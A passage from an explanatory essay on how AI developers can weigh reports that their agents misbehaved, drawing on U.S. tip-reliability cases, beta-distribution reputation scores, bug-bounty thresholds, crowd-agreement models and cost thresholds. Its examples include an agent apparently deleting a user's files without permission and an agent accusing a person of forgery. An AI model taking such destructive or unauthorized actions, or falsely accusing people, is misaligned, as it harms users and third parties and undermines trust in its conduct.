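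In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court majority agreed that an anonymous letter to police would not have justified a search by itself, because it gave almost no sign that the writer was honest or how the writer knew. The details police confirmed made up for that. The Court also dropped a rule that a tip had to pass separate tests of the informant's honesty and source of knowledge. Strength on one could now offset weakness on the other, and a detailed firsthand account could get extra weight even if the informant's motives were doubtful. On that reasoning, a developer shouldn't discard a detailed report just because it came from a competitor.

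Not every confirmed detail makes an accusation more credible. In 1995 an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers frisked someone who matched the description and found a gun. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled the search unlawful. The accurate description showed only that the caller could see the bus stop, and a tip has to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality" as well as in identifying a person. Finding the gun didn't make the search lawful, because only what the officers knew beforehand counted.

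Reports about agents are full of details like the plaid shirt. If Daniel names the right agent, drive and Sunday, he shows that he works with Ruth, but he would know all of that whether or not the agent had deleted anything. The page showing 340 deletions in four seconds does bear on the accusation.

The U.S. Supreme Court was more willing to trust a 911 caller in *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014). A woman told the operator that a silver Ford pickup had run her off the road. (She had apparently given her name, but the courts treated her as anonymous because the prosecution never introduced the recording.) Officers found the truck, followed it for five minutes, stopped it and discovered 30 pounds of marijuana. Five of the nine justices thought the call was enough to justify the stop because the caller claimed to be an eyewitness, called soon after the event, and used a system that can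 trace callers.

Scalia, dissenting in *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), disputes each of these reasons. Claiming to be an eyewitness doesn't make the claim true. Anyone who saw the truck could have given its plate number, and the caller had plenty of time to make up the rest. Traceability discourages lies only if callers know about it. The officers had also watched the truck for five minutes and seen faultless driving, which was evidence that the driver wasn't drunk.

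For reports about agents, the dissent is more convincing about promptness, since an AI system can produce a fake transcript in seconds. Its point about traceability is also practical, because recording who sends each report deters liars only if they are told that their identity is recorded. But these cases concern when the police may stop or search someone, and a developer can search its own logs without a warrant.

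### Scoring a track record

If a reporter comes back, the developer can start to keep score. A simple way uses the beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible level of reliability is. The score is the average of that curve:

score = (*s* + *a*) / (*s* + *f* + *a* + *b*)

Here *s* is the number of the person's reports that checkers upheld, and *f* is the number they rejected. *a* and *b* set a newcomer's starting score by acting as imaginary earlier reports, *a* of them upheld and *b* rejected. In a channel where 10% of reports are true, *a* = 1 and *b* = 9 would be sensible. A newcomer then starts at 1/10, or 10%, and reaches 4/13, or 31%, after three upheld reports and 13/22, or 59%, after twelve.

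Starting everyone at 50% may seem fairer. The table compares the two choices.

| Record | Newcomers start at 10% (*a* = 1, *b* = 9) | Newcomers start at 50% (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 10% | 50% |
| 3 upheld, 0 rejected | 31% | 80% |
| 12 upheld, 0 rejected | 59% | 93% |
| 4 upheld, 6 rejected | 25% | 42% |
| 0 upheld, 5 rejected | 7% | 14% |

Suppose 1,000 newcomers each send a report and 10% of the reports are true. A developer that gives newcomers a starting reliability score of 50% will expect 500 true reports and get 100. It will also rank someone with four upheld reports out of ten below a newcomer, although that person has been right four times as often as the average reporter. Someone whose first five reports were all rejected can raise their score from 14% to 50% by opening a new account. If the starting score were 10%, opening a new account would raise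 their score by only three percentage points.

The share of valid reports in real channels has been much closer to 10% than to 50%. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, last edited in 2015, put the average share in its programs at 19% and Facebook's share at 4.6%.

The sum of *a* and *b* determines how quickly a score moves. Setting *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9 also starts newcomers at 10%, but a single upheld report would then lift them to 55%, compared with 18% under the first choice. To choose between the two, a channel can look at past newcomers whose first report proved true and calculate how often their second did too. A rate near 18% favors the slower score, while one near 55% means that reporters differ greatly in reliability, so a single true report is strong evidence about the person who made it.

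Reports that nobody could settle should count in neither *s* nor *f*. Otherwise Daniel's score would fall because the developer's log had expired.

A reporter's score can replace the channel's base rate as the starting point for judging a new report, which the evidence then adjusts. Daniel's history page had a likelihood ratio of 4, which raised his report from 10% to 31%. With the same page, a report from someone with three upheld reports would rise from 31% to 64%. This method slightly overrates people who always attach such pages, because their record already reflects the habit.

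A reporter's record on one kind of claim is also weak evidence of their reliability on another. Someone who has found 30 flaws in software by reading its code may be no better than Daniel at remembering what was in a folder.

### Spending a good reputation

The formula assumes that each reporter's reliability stays constant, which a dishonest reporter can exploit. Suppose a rival company files twelve true reports about trivial faults, which AI tools make easy to find, and raises its score to 59%. If it then invents a serious incident and the developer exposes the lie, its score only falls to 13/23, or 57%. Five exposed lies would leave it at 48%, still nearly five times a newcomer's score.

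A channel could reset the score of anyone it catches fabricating evidence, but count an honest mistake as one ordinary rejection. It could also keep separate scores for minor and serious reports, so that a record of reporting spelling errors doesn't make an accusation of data theft more credible. Letting old reports expire limits the value of an account that someone has bought or kept in reserve, but it also means that a person who reports one real incident every two years is always scored as a newcomer.

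A patient attacker can still build a good record and then lie once, when it matters most. A developer should therefore never take an expensive or irreversible step based only on a reporter's record.

### What Node.js did with newcomers

HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal, the company's track-record score, as the average reputation a person has gained or lost per report, on a scale from −10 to 7. Duplicates and reports that a program closes as "informative" don't count. HackerOne doesn't calculate Signal until a person has more than three closed reports, so newcomers have no score rather than a low one, and each program has to decide how to interpret a missing score.

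In January 2026 the volunteers who run Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, began to require a Signal of at least 1.0, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They had received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, all of them invalid according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project. Newcomers with no Signal could still submit reports until February 19, when the project closed HackerOne to them as well and told them to message its security volunteers on Slack, a chat service. In Admiralty code terms, Node.js first accepted sources marked F, then began to treat them like sources marked E.

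The project still received 65 reports in March, the first full month after the change, compared with an average of about 15 a month over two years (352 in total), according to a later update from the OpenJS Foundation (2026). The number might have been higher if newcomers had been able to submit. The team has also started to judge reports by their content. A language model compares each report with past vulnerabilities and the project's description of what counts as an attack, then gives a confidence score. Reporters must now supply a working example in JavaScript, which a first-time reporter can do as easily as a veteran, and which saves volunteers from having to translate examples from other languages.

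Other programs let newcomers prove themselves. GitHub (2026) introduced a threshold in July but said that researchers below it would get up to four initial submissions. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* allows three trial reports, shared across all the programs whose thresholds a person doesn't meet. An accepted report restores all three. Someone who uses them up without success has to wait 90 days.

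If each of a newcomer's reports has a 10% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of three is valid is 27%. For a skilled newcomer who is right half the time, it is 88%. The trial is therefore good at finding talented researchers, but it is less useful to someone who has one true thing to report and has already used up the three reports on honest mistakes.

HackerOne's documentation also states that a higher threshold doesn't completely exclude anyone, which seems to conflict with Node.js's February notice. Perhaps Node.js used a different setting, or HackerOne has since changed its rules.

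HackerOne's identity check for bounty programs makes a bad record harder to discard. The check can take up to 72 hours, according to HackerOne's *ID Verification*. Verified researchers can get a forwarding email address that hides their real one from the companies they write to. Bugcrowd, a competitor, introduced a similar check in May. The company also limits how much accounts with poor records can submit, and bans accounts with ten or more invalid reports. If Bugcrowd counted invalid reports without considering valid ones, an honest person whose reports were valid 10% of the time could expect a ban after about 11 reports.

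Report volume has kept growing despite the checks. HackerOne phased in its identity requirement between July and September, and Lee reports that this was its busiest quarter ever, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than the quarter before. He adds that in October the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Several changes took effect at about the same time, so the identity requirement may explain only part of that speed.

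Very little is known about the valid reports these rules have kept out. Node.js, the OpenJS Foundation and Lee give figures for the reports that arrived, and nobody can inspect reports that discouraged newcomers never sent. A channel could estimate the loss by admitting some newcomers at random. Suppose it turns away 1,000 reports a month from newcomers, then starts admitting 100 of them and finds that four are valid. It is probably losing about 36 valid reports among the other 900. With only four valid reports to judge from, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the channel would need several months of data to narrow the estimate.

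### Learning who is reliable from who agrees

A channel may have no confirmed verdicts from which to calculate anyone's record. If many people have judged the same items, it can estimate their reliability from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979) worked out how in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, using five anesthetists' assessments of 45 patients. Applied to volunteers who judge whether agents' public posts break a site's rules, their method works as follows:

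1. Guess the answer for each post by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out how often each volunteer flags posts that break the rules and how often each flags posts that don't. Work out the share of posts that break the rules as well.
3. Use those rates to calculate a new probability for each post, giving more weight to the more accurate volunteers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

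Suppose 20 volunteers have judged 1,000 posts, and the calculation settles on an estimate that 40% of the posts break the rules. Maya flags 90% of the bad posts and 10% of the good ones. Lena flags 80% and 20%. Tom flags half of each, so his flags carry no information. Lena and Tom flag a new post and Maya doesn't. The odds that the post breaks the rules start at 2 to 3. Lena's flag multiplies them by 4, Tom's by 1, and the lack of a flag from Maya by 1/9 (0.1 ÷ 0.9). The result is 8 to 27, or a 23% chance, although a majority vote would find that the post breaks the rules. If the three err independently, then over many posts a majority vote would be right 85% of the time and the weighted method 90%.

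With only two volunteers, the method can't show which one is wrong when they disagree. It also assumes that volunteers make mistakes independently. If 12 of the 20 volunteers belong to a campaign and vote together, the first step adopts the campaign's answers, and later steps may then mark the eight honest volunteers as unreliable.

Occasional expert verdicts can help show how reliable each reporter is. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes Detective, a system for a social network whose users flag false news stories. Each day Detective picks a few stories to send to an expert and uses the verdicts to update its estimate of each user's accuracy. A user who reliably flags true stories is also useful, because their flag is evidence that a story is true.

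Detective also gives unknown users a chance by drawing an accuracy level for each user at random from the range the evidence allows, then choosing stories as if those draws were correct. The same method works with beta scores. A newcomer who starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 9 would draw a reliability above 30% about one time in 25, and would then get more attention than their average score alone would give them. Someone with 20 rejected reports and no successes would draw a reliability that high about three times in 100,000.

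In simulations on a network of real Facebook friendships, Detective did better than a method that ignored differences between users, and came close to one that was given everyone's true accuracy. It also remained effective when many users flagged stories dishonestly. But the users' behavior was simulated, so the results don't show how well it would work against people who adapt to it.

X's Community Notes deals with the campaign problem in another way. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the program, the software models each rating roughly like this:

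rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates viewpoints from how people have rated other notes, without asking anyone about politics. If people on one side like a note and people on the other don't, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the difference, and the note gets little credit for helpfulness. Suppose 90 raters from one side and ten from the other rate two notes. The first note is approved by 95% of the larger group and 5% of the smaller, so its raw approval is 86%. The second is approved by 75% of each group. After adjusting for viewpoint, the first note's approval falls to about 50% while the second's stays at 75%, so the second is much more likely to appear.

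Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw the selected notes were less likely to share the posts. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, judged about 97% of a sample of 205 notes to be accurate. However, a note isn't shown to everyone if the two sides don't agree on it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for *Rated Not Helpful* (2024). Users had written accurate notes for all of them, but X didn't show those notes to everyone on 209 of the posts.

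These methods would suit a public event like the attack on Shambaugh, but not the loss of Daniel's folder. Community Notes needs at least five ratings to produce a result, and five strangers rating Daniel's report could judge only whether he sounds sincere. Many agent incidents have only one witness, and the best substitute for a second witness is another record of the event.

### How sure the developer needs to be

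The developer doesn't have to settle whether Daniel is right before it does anything. It needs to know whether the chance is high enough for a particular step. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *C* the cost of taking the step if the report is false, and *L* the loss from not taking it if the report is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is the better choice when

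*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If ignoring a true report would be nine times as harmful as acting on a false one, *C* is 1, *L* is 9, and the threshold is 10%. The harm values in the next table are invented, but the order of the steps is realistic.

| Step | *C* | *L* | Act above | Daniel, at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs | 1 | 99 | 1% | Yes |
| Have an engineer search them | 1 | 9 | 10% | Yes |
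| Switch off deletion for every user | 1 | 1 | 50% | No |
| Accuse someone publicly | 19 | 1 | 95% | No |

Saving logs takes a little storage and some privacy, but failing to save them may destroy the only evidence. A report from a newcomer with no attachment, at 10%, is far above the threshold for saving logs, and so is one from someone with five rejected reports, at 7%. The reporter's reliability therefore hardly matters for this step, and a developer could save the relevant logs automatically whenever a report names a session, an account or a time. Reliability matters most for a public accusation, because nobody can fully take it back. This applies whether Daniel is considering naming the developer in the press or the developer is considering publicly blaming Ruth.

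*L* covers only the loss that the step would prevent. If Daniel's contracts can't be recovered, their value doesn't justify switching off deletion for everyone, but the value of the folders the agent might delete next week could.

How probable the claims need to be also depends on the action being considered. A journalist needs to be confident that all of Daniel's claims are true before accusing the developer of letting its agent destroy files without permission. An engineer deciding whether to search the logs needs only a reasonable chance that the agent did something wrong.

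Liars can exploit this formula because a larger *L* lowers the threshold, and the reporter is often the one describing the danger. In *Florida v. J.L.*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to relax the rules for every tip about a gun, but left open whether a report of a bomb might justify a search on weaker evidence. A rule that accepted less evidence for graver accusations would reward people for making them. Scalia had a similar fear in the pickup truck case, that a malicious caller could get a driver stopped just by alleging a traffic violation. Bug hunters already label nearly everything critical. The developer should estimate *L* from what it knows about the agent, such as whether it can delete files without a backup, and give little weight to how severe the reporter says the danger is.

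### People who report only once

Scoring reporters by their track records favors people who report often, and most victims don't. Helen had no account until the day an agent accused her of forgery. Any scoring system would give her and Daniel the average score of unknown reporters, most of whom were wrong.

This estimate depends on which newcomers the developer groups Daniel with, though one could defend it as the best available, since the developer doesn't know whether he is more reliable than the others. Suppose 1,000 newcomers include 800 bounty hunters, whose reports are true 5% of the time, and 200 bystanders, whose reports are true 30% of the time, for an average of 10%. If the developer starts Daniel at 10%, his history page raises the estimate to 31%. If it starts him at 30% with the other bystanders, the same page raises the estimate to 63%, which would change the answer for switching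 off deletion in the table above.

Grouping reporters to estimate their reliability has risks. Bounty hunters will pose as bystanders if that helps them, so the developer should sort reporters by something bounty hunters won't want to fake, such as giving up any claim to a reward. Some groupings would also be unfair even if they improved the estimates. People who write in clumsy English might send more mistaken reports on average, but marking them all down would punish careful reporters for other people's errors. The low rating could also persist after the group's reports improve, because a developer that never checks them won't find out.

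The same thing can happen to newcomers in general. Suppose an engineer can check 20 reports a day. Each day, 20 reports arrive from regular reporters, who are right 60% of the time, and 100 from newcomers, who are right 10% of the time. If the engineer starts with reports from the highest-scoring reporters, much as platforms in Europe start with trusted flaggers' notices, the 20 checks find 12 true reports a day. The newcomers' ten true reports are never checked, so their senders never get the upheld report that would raise their scores.

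Reserving five of the 20 checks for randomly chosen newcomers would reduce the number of true reports found from 12 to about 9.5. This is worthwhile only if a newcomer's true report matters more than six times as much as a regular's. That may well be the case if regulars mostly report flaws that somebody else would find within days, while each newcomer is the only witness to a loss. If the two kinds of report were closer in importance, the developer could reserve fewer checks, or give the reserved checks first to newcomers who attach evidence and then choose at random among the rest.
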